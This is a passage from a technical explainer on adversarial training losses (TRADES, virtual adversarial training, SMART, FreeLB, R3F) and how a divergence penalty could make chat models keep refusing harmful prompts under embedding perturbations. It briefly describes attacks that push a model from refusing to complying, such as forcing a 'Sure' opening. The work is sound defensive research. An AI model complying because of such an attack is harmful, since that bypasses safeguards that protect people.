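    update the weights once, using the batch average of the loss
```

The TRADES experiments on small colour photographs used $K = 10$ steps, a step size of $\alpha = 0.007$ and a radius of $\varepsilon = 0.031$, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Ten steps can cover 0.07, slightly more than the allowed region's width of 0.062.

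The search uses the divergence objective from the previous section, which does not include the label $y$. The weight update needs the model's output on both the clean and the perturbed input. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* notes that existing implementations keep both forward passes in memory, which it identifies as a limitation for large models.

### Why the search starts from noise

At the clean input, the search compares the model's output with itself, so the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. A signed step multiplies $\alpha$ by the sign of the gradient, which is zero here, so a search that started at the clean input would never leave it. The penalty would then be zero, and TRADES would reduce to ordinary training.

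The slope is still very small close to the clean input. The table starts with a model that refuses a harmful prompt with probability 0.95 and shows how the divergence and the model's loss on the refusal change as a perturbation lowers that probability.

| Probability of refusing | Loss on the refusal | Divergence from the clean output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0513 | 0 |
| 0.94 | 0.0619 | 0.0009 |
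| 0.93 | 0.0726 | 0.0034 |

The loss on the refusal rises by almost the same amount at each step, so a search that increases it can follow its slope from the start. The divergence rises by 0.0009 and then by 0.0025. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change, so its slope is zero when there is no change.

Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about one-thirtieth of the radius, is enough to start the search. The gradient at the noisy input is tiny, but the step uses only its sign, so every pixel value still moves by the full 0.007. Steps proportional to the gradient would make little progress at first.

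### What each loss changes in the model

The refusal example from the first section shows how TRADES differs from plain adversarial training. A model refuses a harmful prompt with probability 0.95, and a perturbation lowers this to 0.60. The label is "refuse". Plain adversarial training uses only the perturbed output:

$$-\ln 0.60 = 0.511$$

TRADES with $\beta = 6$ uses both:

$$-\ln 0.95 + 6 \times 0.333 = 0.051 + 2.00 = 2.05$$

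A larger loss does not by itself make TRADES stricter, since multiplying any loss by four would leave its minimum in the same place. The gradients are more informative than the size of the loss. A network with two outputs in effect computes the log-odds of refusing, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The next table shows how strongly each loss term pushes the log-odds, where positive numbers mean a push towards refusal.

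| Loss term | Push at the clean prompt | Push at the perturbed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial loss | 0 | +0.40 |
| TRADES clean loss | +0.05 | 0 |
| TRADES penalty, β = 6 | −0.72 | +2.10 |

The TRADES penalty pushes the clean and perturbed outputs towards each other, whereas plain adversarial training pushes the perturbed output towards the label and affects the clean output only through the shared weights. The penalty makes refusal more likely on the perturbed prompt but less likely on the clean one, since either change reduces the divergence. The clean loss counteracts the drop on the clean prompt, but its push is much weaker here. As the outputs converge, the penalty's push fades, while the clean loss continues to favour refusal. With a large $\beta$, the model can end up with less certain outputs on clean inputs, which is one way the penalty can reduce accuracy.

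Zhang and colleagues also allow swapping the two outputs in the penalty. The reversed divergence is 0.556 nats, which would make the total loss 3.39, so the same $\beta$ balances the two terms differently in each version.

### Training without labels

If the label in this example changed to "comply", the plain adversarial loss would rise to 0.916 and push the model's output in the opposite direction. The penalty would stay the same, because it compares only the model's two outputs. Zhang and colleagues suggested using extra unlabelled data to estimate the penalty more accurately, and such data has since proved useful in adversarial training more generally. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) lists unlabelled data among the methods that have improved the achievable trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

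The penalty can lower accuracy under perturbation because it also preserves wrong answers. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) gives a formula for an extreme case, in which a model choosing between two answers is right less than half the time. Making this model's answers more stable lowers its accuracy under perturbation, because changing a wrong answer makes it right and the model has more wrong answers than right ones.

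### Adversarial logit pairing and other penalties

Adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018, also charges a model for responding differently to clean and perturbed inputs. Logits are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Write $z(x)$ for the logits and $L$ for the loss on the correct label. As Zhang and colleagues describe the method, its training loss is

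$$a\, L(x+\delta, y) + (1-a)\, L(x, y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\|z(x) - z(x+\delta)\|_2$$

where $a$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Logit pairing searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss on the correct label, while TRADES searches for the one that most increases its own penalty. Unless $a$ is zero, logit pairing also trains the model directly on the label at the perturbed input, which TRADES never does.

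TRADES and logit pairing also use different distance measures. Suppose a two-output model has logits of 3 and 0 on the clean input and 5 and 2 on the perturbed one. Both pairs give probabilities of 0.953 and 0.047, because only the difference between the logits matters. The KL divergence is therefore zero, but the Euclidean distance between the two pairs is 2.83, so logit pairing penalises a change that has no effect on the output probabilities.

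Zhang and colleagues did not test logit pairing, but they did test other penalties on the same photographs under a PGD attack. Stability training, a 2016 method that penalises changes in the output under random noise, kept 94.64% accuracy on clean images but only 0.15% under attack. A penalty on the size of the loss gradient gave 95.34% and 0%, while TRADES with $\beta = 6$ gave 84.92% and 56.61%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on computing the penalty at a damaging perturbation found by search.

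### The penalty weight

In the example with alternating strips, the TRADES objective leads to the Bayes-optimal classifier as $\beta$ approaches zero and to the constant classifier as $\beta$ grows without limit. Zhang and colleagues tested values of $\beta$ between these extremes on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a medium-sized network for each value and attacked it with 20-step PGD.

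| β | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.5% | 91.3% |
| 0.4 | 41.5% | 87.9% |
| 1 | 44.7% | 87.0% |
| 2 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 5 | 50.6% | 81.7% |

The trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy worsened as $\beta$ rose. Between 0.1 and 1, accuracy under attack improved by about 4.2 points for each point of clean accuracy lost. Between 1 and 5, it improved by only 1.1 points for each point lost.

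The drop in clean accuracy also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, the same increase in $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under attack by 4.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because digits are easier to classify. These results date from 2019, and later image classifiers do considerably better on both measures, so the results are more useful for illustrating the effect of $\beta$ than for estimating how much clean accuracy robust training sacrifices today.

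### TRADES against plain adversarial training

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used a larger network with the same architecture as that of Mądry and colleagues.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

With $\beta = 6$, TRADES scored 9.6 points higher than plain adversarial training under attack and 2.4 points lower on clean images. With $\beta = 1$, it was slightly better on both measures. When Zhang and colleagues reproduced the plain method for another test, its clean accuracy was 85.49%, so retraining alone can shift these figures by nearly two points. The gain under attack at $\beta = 6$ is too large for retraining alone to explain. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered that model's accuracy only from 56.61% to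 56.43%. On handwritten digits, the two methods were nearly equal, at 96.01% for plain adversarial training and 96.07% for TRADES.

TRADES was also the basis of the winning entry in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which received about 2,000 submissions. The organisers scored each defence by the size of the smallest perturbation that defeated it, and the winning entry's average was 11.41% larger than the runner-up's.

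The best recent comparison is in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, which covers fine-tuning instead of training from scratch. It pairs each loss with 40 pretrained image classifiers on six small datasets and tests them on clean images, three types of adversarial perturbation and common defects such as blur. After 50 epochs of training all the weights, TRADES did better overall, and the ten highest-ranked combinations all used it. The top-ranked classifier averaged about 66% accuracy across the tests with TRADES and 53% with plain adversarial training.

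The advantage was greatest in the largest models, but it disappeared among attention-based classifiers, where the two losses did equally well on average. Most language models also use attention. Results were mixed under tighter training budgets. After five epochs, TRADES ranked first and plain adversarial training ranked second and third. When only the final layer was trainable, the same classifier took the first two places, first with plain adversarial training and second with TRADES.

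The study did not test TRADES at its best. It fixed $\beta$ at 1 because plain adversarial training has no comparable setting to tune, but the large gain in the 2019 experiments came at $\beta = 6$. It also found the perturbations for both losses by increasing cross-entropy, whereas TRADES normally finds them by increasing the divergence.

The study also found that, among classifiers that were already adversarially trained, switching to a different loss for fine-tuning gave the best result on five of the six datasets. But all of these classifiers had started with plain adversarial training, so switching always meant using TRADES, and the experiment cannot separate the benefit of switching from the benefit of TRADES itself.

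*A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers image models with 5 to 90 million parameters and states that language models need a separate study. Its results give some reason to try TRADES on a chat model, but little reason to expect it to beat plain adversarial training. Image researchers haven't settled on one of the two either. Teymourian and colleagues use both as reference points for the best results that their one-step training, which needs less compute, could be expected to match.

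### Whether the trade-off is inherent

The example with alternating strips depends on perturbations that change the correct answer. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that a trade-off can also exist when there is a reliable clue to the answer that no attack can change. In their model, the label $y$ is +1 or −1. One feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, for example 0.95, and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are very noisy, each with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

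Averaging many noisy features can predict the label well, even though each one alone is almost useless. With 10,000 features and $\eta = 0.03$, the average has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses only the average is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 shifts that mean to 0.03 in the wrong direction, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The same attack hardly affects the reliable feature, whose values are 1 and −1.

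Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1 - \gamma$ has an accuracy under attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\gamma$$

against perturbations of size $2\eta$ or more. For $p = 0.95$ the limit is $19\gamma$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore reach at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% can reach at most 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the reliable and noisy features disagree, such as when the reliable feature is +1 and the noisy ones point to −1. When the true label is −1, such inputs occur naturally 5% of the time, because the reliable feature is wrong. When the true label is +1, the attacker can produce them 95% of the time. The two cases are indistinguishable, so the classifier must give the same answer in both. Answering +1 raises accuracy under attack by 19 times as much as it lowers accuracy on clean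 inputs, but even that is too large a loss for a classifier with very high clean accuracy.

More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the distribution itself. In this setting, the best robust classifier uses only the reliable feature and scores 95% with or without an attack. It is less certain that real datasets have the same structure. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge the common view that people are both accurate and robust, which would mean that such classifiers exist. They reply that people score below machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile clues that people ignore. Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, a current model may still get some of its accuracy from such clues and lose it in adversarial training.

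Their experiments on real images fit this account but do not establish it. With little training data, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits, because it effectively created extra examples. As the dataset grew, the benefit faded, and adversarially trained models eventually became less accurate than ordinary ones.

The loss of clean accuracy has persisted in image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from a public leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. For perturbations that limit the change to each pixel value, the average gap in clean accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons used a related architecture because no figure was available for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap was 14.0 points, based on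 ten models. Only two robust models in the main comparison had higher clean accuracy than their counterparts, by 0.4 points each.

The persistent gap between clean and robust accuracy reflects the limits of current methods and may be larger than the data make unavoidable. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. TRADES with $\beta = 6$ scored 84.92% and 56.61% at almost the same radius, against the weaker 20-step search used in 2019. The newer model is much larger, so the loss function doesn't explain all of the improvement, but much of the 2019 trade-off clearly did not come from the images.

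Wang and colleagues improved accuracy further by choosing which weights to train. They fine-tuned only the 5% of weights with the largest gradients during adversarial training. On one image classifier, this raised clean accuracy by 3.04 points and accuracy under attack by 2.83 points compared with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The data and pretrained model were the same, so part of the accuracy lost with LoRA came from the fine-tuning method.

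## Smoothness penalties in the fine-tuning of text classifiers

Researchers first applied smoothness penalties to language models to improve accuracy, several years before jailbreaks became a concern. They were training models to classify text, often with only a few thousand labelled examples. A large model can overfit so few examples, which means it fits them almost perfectly without learning a rule that works on new text. An overfitted model may give very different answers to nearly identical inputs, so penalising such differences might improve its accuracy on ordinary, unaltered text.

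### Virtual adversarial training

The TRADES penalty closely resembles one from an earlier method, virtual adversarial training, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, tested on image classifiers. It adds this term to the clean loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x+\delta)\big)$$

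Here $\hat\theta$ is a copy of the current weights that training treats as constant. The clean output is therefore a fixed target, and the penalty moves only the perturbed output towards it, whereas the TRADES penalty moves both. The method is called "virtual" because it uses the model's own output in place of a correct label, which lets it learn from unlabelled data.

In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) explained why a single gradient step can find a good perturbation. Close to the clean input, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. The worst perturbation of a given length points along the dominant eigenvector of $H$, the direction in which the output is most sensitive. The search takes a random vector of length 0.000001, computes the gradient of the divergence there, and rescales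 it to length $\varepsilon$. In effect, this multiplies the random vector by $H$, which amplifies the most sensitive direction. Further steps brought no substantial improvement.

As a control, they applied the same penalty to perturbations in random directions. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 6.67% without a penalty, 6.30% with random directions and 5.81% with the search. The gap was much wider when only 100 of the handwritten digits in the training set had labels, with errors of 6.81% for random directions and 1.36% for the search.

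Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied the method to text by perturbing word embeddings. A model could make perturbations of a fixed size harmless by learning larger embeddings, so they rescaled the embeddings to a standard size. They said the method was meant only to improve accuracy, not to defend against attacks, because a perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word and an attacker would presumably have no access to the embedding layer.

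On IMDB film reviews, the classifier's error fell from 7.39% to 6.78% with random noise and to 5.91% with virtual adversarial training. Both methods also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews, so the extra data does not explain the difference between them. Virtual adversarial training also changed the embeddings, moving "bad" from the third-closest word to "good" to the 21st. The two words were probably close at first because they fit the same grammatical positions.

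On short snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, however, the penalty raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. The dataset had about 9,600 labelled training snippets, and the researchers added 7.9 million unlabelled ones. They suspect the penalty on the unlabelled text overwhelmed the clean loss, so the model learned to give stable answers instead of correct ones.

### The two parts of SMART

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, applied a similar penalty to the fine-tuning of much larger pretrained models. They used BERT-base, a Google model with 110 million parameters, and RoBERTa-large, a stronger model of the same type with 356 million. They credit the penalty to the work on virtual adversarial training and TRADES. Their full objective has three terms:

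$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta) + \lambda_s R_s(\theta) + \mu D(\theta, \tilde\theta)$$

$L$ is the clean loss and $R_s$ is the smoothness penalty, averaged over the training examples. For each example, $R_s$ uses the symmetrised KL divergence at the worst perturbation of the embeddings:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x) \,\|\, p_\theta(x+\delta)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta) \,\|\, p_\theta(x)\big) \Big]$$

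In the earlier example, where a perturbation lowers the probability of refusing from 0.95 to 0.60, this sum is 0.889 nats. For tasks where the model predicts a number, SMART uses the squared difference between the two predictions.

The proximal term $D$ limits how far each update changes the model, to preserve what it learned in pretraining. It is the symmetrised divergence between the outputs of the current weights $\theta$ and those of $\tilde\theta$, a running average of earlier weights, on the same unperturbed input. If the averaged weights give an answer a probability of 0.95 and the current weights give it 0.60, the term is 0.889.

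Jiang and colleagues set $\mu$ to 1 and chose the penalty weight $\lambda_s$ from 1, 3 and 5. The radius $\varepsilon$ was 0.00001 for each number in an embedding. The search started from random noise of about that size and took one step, with a step size of 0.001. Because the step size was a hundred times the radius, the projection put a number at the edge of the allowed region whenever its gradient was more than a few per cent of the largest.

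This region is very small. An embedding in BERT-base has 768 dimensions, so each token's embedding can move at most 0.00028 in the Euclidean norm. Xhonneux and colleagues later used a radius of 0.05 for the chat model Mistral 7B, about 180 times as large, although typical embedding lengths differ between the two models. For small perturbations, the divergence grows with the square of the perturbation's size, so SMART's penalty is tiny unless the model is extremely sensitive.

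### What each part contributed

The main tests were from GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. In two of them, RTE and MNLI, the model must judge whether one text follows from another. Jiang and colleagues removed each part of SMART in turn and measured BERT-base on five tasks. The figures are accuracies in per cent, except for the MRPC figures, which are F1 scores combining precision and recall.

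| Task | Training examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | SMART | Without smoothness penalty | Without proximal term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 84.5 | 85.6 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 89.0 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 63.5 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.2 |

The largest gain, 7.7 points on RTE, hardly depended on the smoothness penalty. Without the penalty, the score was 0.4 points lower, a difference of one example in the 277-example development set. Removing only the proximal term did not change the score. Either part alone therefore gave nearly the whole gain, perhaps because both restrain fine-tuning on a small dataset. The two parts look more like substitutes on RTE, although Jiang and colleagues describe them as complementary.

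The smoothness penalty was the more useful part of the method on all four tasks. Removing it eliminated 0.8 of the 1.1-point gain on MNLI. On the other three tasks, its advantage over the other part was at most 0.4 points.

Training on several related tasks together, another remedy for scarce data, helped more than SMART on RTE. A version of BERT trained this way scored 79.1 without SMART and 81.2 when Jiang and colleagues added it.

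They also tested RoBERTa-large on ANLI, a set of questions about whether one text follows from another, which people wrote over three rounds to fool existing models. Accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.1% when the training data combined ANLI with three other datasets. The paper's text gives a gain of 7.4 points, but the scores in its table differ by 3.4. The gain came mainly from the third round's questions, where accuracy rose from 44.4% to 50.3%. Accuracy fell from 73.8% to 72.4% on the first round's questions.

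This is some evidence that SMART helps with difficult text written by people, which is closer to a jailbreak than a shifted embedding is. But the ablation covered only GLUE tasks, so it is unclear whether the smoothness penalty or the proximal term produced the ANLI gain. The baseline score also came from the researchers who built ANLI, so differences in fine-tuning could account for part of the gain.

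### FreeLB: the task loss at perturbed embeddings

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) also perturbs embeddings to improve accuracy, but without a smoothness penalty. It trains the model to give the correct label at the perturbed input, as in plain adversarial training, and never compares the clean and perturbed outputs.

Plain adversarial training runs $K$ PGD steps and trains only on the final perturbation. FreeLB also trains on the intermediate perturbations. At each step, the backward pass that computes the gradient for the embeddings can also compute the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these weight gradients over the $K$ steps and then updates the weights once.

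FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall GLUE test score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. On RTE, the median of five RoBERTa-large runs rose from 85.6 to 88.1. The models also became smoother without an explicit penalty. Zhu and colleagues used 2,000 PGD steps to search for the largest increase in loss near each example in a grammar task. The median increase was 0.00061 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.00014 after FreeLB.

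Adversarial training usually lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers, as Zhu and colleagues point out, but it raised the clean accuracy of these language models. The small fine-tuning datasets may be one reason, since Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar gain on images when training data was scarce.

SMART scored higher than FreeLB on six of eight GLUE tasks with RoBERTa-large. SMART also has the proximal term, so this result does not establish that a divergence penalty is better than training on the perturbed task loss.

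### R3F: random noise in place of the search

*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) keeps SMART's symmetrised divergence but removes the search for an adversarial perturbation. Its method, R3F, adds random noise to the embeddings and penalises the resulting change in output, with no proximal term.

"Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse" estimates that a training step takes as much compute as 3 forward passes in ordinary fine-tuning, 4 in R3F, and 6 in SMART or FreeLB with a one-step search, counting a backward pass as two forward passes.

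R3F needs less computation than SMART and did at least as well on many tasks. With RoBERTa-large, both methods scored 91.1 on MNLI, and R3F scored 71.2 on the grammar task against 70.6 for SMART. These R3F scores are the best of ten runs, and the SMART scores come from the SMART paper. Aghajanyan and colleagues also ran SMART on three tasks, with ten random seeds each, and R3F had both the higher median and the higher maximum.

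Training for longer and correcting a known flaw in the optimiser raised the median RTE score of the ordinary fine-tuning baseline from 86.6 to 87.4. Some of the gains credited to special methods on small datasets may therefore come from better tuning.

"Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse" attributes R3F's benefit to preserving general knowledge from pretraining. The paper tests this by fine-tuning RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of film reviews, freezing it, and training one new layer on top for each of six other tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the worst results on these tasks, and R3F or a variant of it gave the best on all six.

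### Whether accuracy requires a worst-case search

FreeLB differs from SMART in its loss, and R3F differs from SMART in how it chooses the perturbation. The table also includes NEFTune, a later method that differs from SMART in both ways.

| | Perturbation found by search | Random perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss at the perturbed input | FreeLB | NEFTune |
| Divergence between clean and perturbed outputs | Virtual adversarial training, SMART | R3F |

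In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) added uniform random noise to the embeddings while fine-tuning models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to follow instructions. They compared this method with FreeLB, whose settings they had tuned beforehand, on one 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. ChatGPT judged the model's answers better than those of an older OpenAI model 62.30% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 63.48% after FreeLB and 67.45% after NEFTune.

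The win rate measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, and judges tend to favor long ones. In one NEFTune experiment, the average answer grew from 375 to 1,062 characters. Length does not explain the whole gain, since asking an ordinary model for long and comprehensive answers raised its win rate only from 32% to 48%, compared with 62% for NEFTune. But scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same, so NEFTune mostly improved the quality of the conversation.

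In the earlier experiments by Miyato and colleagues, the search worked better on both images and text. The later experiments used larger pretrained models, but they also differed in task, radius and training data, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

R3F's success is surprising given the mathematics. Miyato and colleagues note that a worst-case penalty acts on the largest eigenvalue of $H$, while a random one acts on the sum of all the eigenvalues. If the output is sensitive along only one of 10,000 directions, random noise produces, on average, one ten-thousandth of the divergence that a perfect search finds at the same radius. A larger penalty weight can partly compensate, but if such a weak penalty still improves accuracy, the gain probably does not come from protecting the most sensitive direction. The RTE ablation and R3F's results on frozen models both suggest that it comes from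 restraining fine-tuning.

When accuracy is the only goal, random noise is a sensible first choice, and an adversarial search is worth the extra computation only if it improves on random noise. This reasoning does not extend to defending against attacks, because stability training also uses a penalty under random noise and gave image classifiers almost no protection against PGD.

### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

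These results on BERT and RoBERTa are now mainly of historical interest. Recent studies examine both random and adversarial perturbations, often with goals other than classification accuracy. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) changes the words themselves, for example by deleting some, in 25% to 100% of the fine-tuning instructions. It tests the models on general knowledge, difficult reasoning and school mathematics, and reports that this training can make a model more resilient to noisy user instructions.

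*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) combines a search with a divergence penalty in reinforcement learning, which here trains a model of images and text by rewarding good answers. The search shifts the embeddings of the instruction to lower the expected reward, while the image and the question stay the same. As in virtual adversarial training, the clean output is a fixed target, but the perturbed output comes first in the KL divergence.

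A 2026 survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, concludes that FreeLB improves generalisation in most scenarios. However, it cites the original FreeLB paper, whose models had at most a few hundred million parameters, so its conclusion is weak evidence about current chat models.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists virtual adversarial training among the penalties that encourage smoothness. According to the paper, these penalties usually require less computation than adversarial training but may be less effective against targeted attacks.

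## The divergence penalty in a model that writes text

SMART and R3F compare two distributions over a few labels. A chat model produces a distribution over its whole vocabulary for each token of its answer, so a penalty on changes in its output has to cover many distributions, each of which depends on the tokens already written.

### From one label to a sequence

Let $E$ be the embeddings of the clean prompt, $\delta$ the perturbation and $a = (a_1, \ldots, a_T)$ an answer whose last token marks its end. Before position $i$ the model has seen the prompt and the earlier answer tokens, $a_{<i}$. Its next-token distributions on the clean and the perturbed prompt are

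$$P_i = p_\theta(\cdot \mid E, a_{<i}) \qquad Q_i = p_\theta(\cdot \mid E + \delta, a_{<i})$$

Both passes use the same answer tokens, so any difference between $P_i$ and $Q_i$ comes from the perturbation. The penalty adds up the divergences:

$$R(\delta, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(P_i \,\|\, Q_i)$$

The TRADES objective for a sequence is then

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ -\log p_\theta(y \mid E) \;+\; \beta \max_{\delta \in S} R(\delta, a) \Big]$$

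The clean loss uses the correct answer $y$. The penalty uses an answer $a$, which can be $y$ or a different answer and stays fixed during the PGD search.

### What the sum over positions measures

A developer cares about whole answers, so the natural quantity is the divergence between the two distributions over every answer the model could write. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that this divergence is generally impossible to compute exactly for neural language models, because there are infinitely many possible strings.

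The chain rule of probability connects this quantity to the penalty. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between its clean and perturbed probabilities is a sum with one term per token. If the clean model chooses the tokens, then token $i$ comes from $P_i$, and the average of its term is $\mathrm{KL}(P_i \| Q_i)$ by definition. Therefore

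$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid E) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid E+\delta)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid E)} \big[ R(\delta, a) \big]$$

The equation holds only if $a$ is sampled from the model's output on the clean prompt. A small example with two-token answers shows what happens otherwise. The model starts with "I" or "Sure", with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05 on the clean prompt and 0.60 and 0.40 on the perturbed one. After "I", the next token is "cannot" or "can", and the perturbation lowers the probability of "cannot" from 0.99 to 0.90. After "Sure", the next token is "here" or "but", and the perturbation raises the probability of "here" from 0.50 to 0.90.

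| Answer | Probability, clean prompt | Probability, perturbed prompt | Sum over positions (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I cannot | 0.9405 | 0.54 | 0.404 |
| I can | 0.0095 | 0.06 | 0.404 |
| Sure here | 0.025 | 0.36 | 0.843 |
| Sure but | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.843 |

The opening token contributes 0.333 nats to every sum. The second token contributes 0.071 after "I" and 0.511 after "Sure". Weighting the sums by the clean probabilities gives an average of 0.426 nats, which equals the divergence between the two distributions over whole answers. Always using "Sure here" gives 0.843, and sampling answers from the perturbed prompt gives an average of 0.580.

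A simpler estimate is the logarithm of the ratio of a sampled answer's two probabilities. Its average is also correct, but it can be negative, which a divergence never is. For "Sure here" it gives −2.67. Amini and colleagues proved that summing the exact divergence at each position is unbiased and never has a higher variance than the simpler estimate. In the example, the standard deviation for a single sampled answer falls from 0.57 to 0.10 nats. When they compared GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews, the sum over positions gave the most stable estimates of the methods they tried.

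### Which answer supplies the positions

For a harmful prompt, using a refusal from the training data takes the least compute, since the clean loss already runs the model on it. But if it is a stock refusal that the model would rarely write, the penalty is measured at positions the model would rarely reach. Sampling answers from the clean model avoids this, although it takes one forward pass per token. A developer could generate all the answers before training for simplicity, but they would come from the original weights, so the estimate would become biased as the weights change.

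A separate reason to use the model's own answers is to preserve its style. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) trains a few new embeddings, placed before the prompt, to make a model ignore injected instructions. It replaces the dataset's answers with responses from the undefended model, and describes this as crucial for keeping the model useful because it preserves the style of its output.

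Sampled answers seldom begin by complying with a harmful request. If a model refuses with probability 0.999, about one sample in a thousand starts to comply, so the penalty rarely compares the clean and perturbed outputs after a word like "Sure". An attacker who can force that opening would exploit those positions. A developer could apply the penalty there by supplying a harmful answer, but the model may continue that answer even on the clean input, in which case matching the clean output would preserve the failure.

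The number of positions also affects the effective weight of the penalty. Teymourian and colleagues set β to 6 for TRADES on CIFAR-10, following the original recommendation, but an image classifier has only one output distribution per image. If a developer sums the penalty over a 200-token answer but averages the clean loss over the same tokens, a β of 6 acts like a β of 1,200. Averaging both terms avoids this problem but dilutes any divergence at the opening token, which often decides whether the model refuses. A divergence of 0.333 nats there, with no change at the other 199 positions, averages 0.0017 nats.

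### The direction of the divergence

TRADES implementations usually put the clean output first in the divergence, but *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the perturbed output first. The order matters most when the model almost always refuses the clean prompt, because the perturbed-first penalty is then larger if a perturbation makes the model comply. For example, if a perturbation lowers the probability of refusal from 0.999 to 0.60, the clean-first divergence is 0.50 nats and the perturbed-first divergence is 2.09 nats. The perturbed-first divergence is larger because it weights compliance by its probability after the perturbation, 0.40, instead of its original probability, 0.001.

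The divergence is harder to estimate for whole answers when the perturbed output comes first. The chain rule then requires answers that the model samples given the perturbed prompt, and their distribution changes with every PGD step. When the clean output comes first, the whole search can use one answer sampled given the clean prompt.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric alternative that compares each distribution with the average of the two. It is at most $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, so a few extreme positions cannot dominate the sum as they can with KL. When the probability of refusal falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the divergence is 0.097 nats. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* uses it at each generation step to measure how stable a finished model's output is under small changes in the input. A developer who used it as a training penalty would need to choose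 β again.

### Gradients through the clean output

TRADES adjusts the model through both the clean and the perturbed input, as *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) notes, whereas virtual adversarial training treats the clean output as a constant. On a harmful prompt, keeping the clean output constant prevents the penalty from rewarding the model for refusing less often when there is no attack.

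It also makes the gradient simpler for sampled answers. If the clean side can change, the exact gradient of the divergence between whole answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_a \big[ \nabla_\theta R(\delta, a) \big] + \mathbb{E}_a \big[ R(\delta, a)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a \mid E) \big]$$

The term after the plus sign appears because changing the weights also changes how likely the clean model is to sample each answer. Standard automatic differentiation of $R$ for a given answer omits this term, so the training step follows the wrong gradient. If the clean output is held constant, the term is zero and the usual calculation is correct. The search for $\delta$ needs no correction in either version, because the perturbation does not affect answers sampled from the clean prompt.

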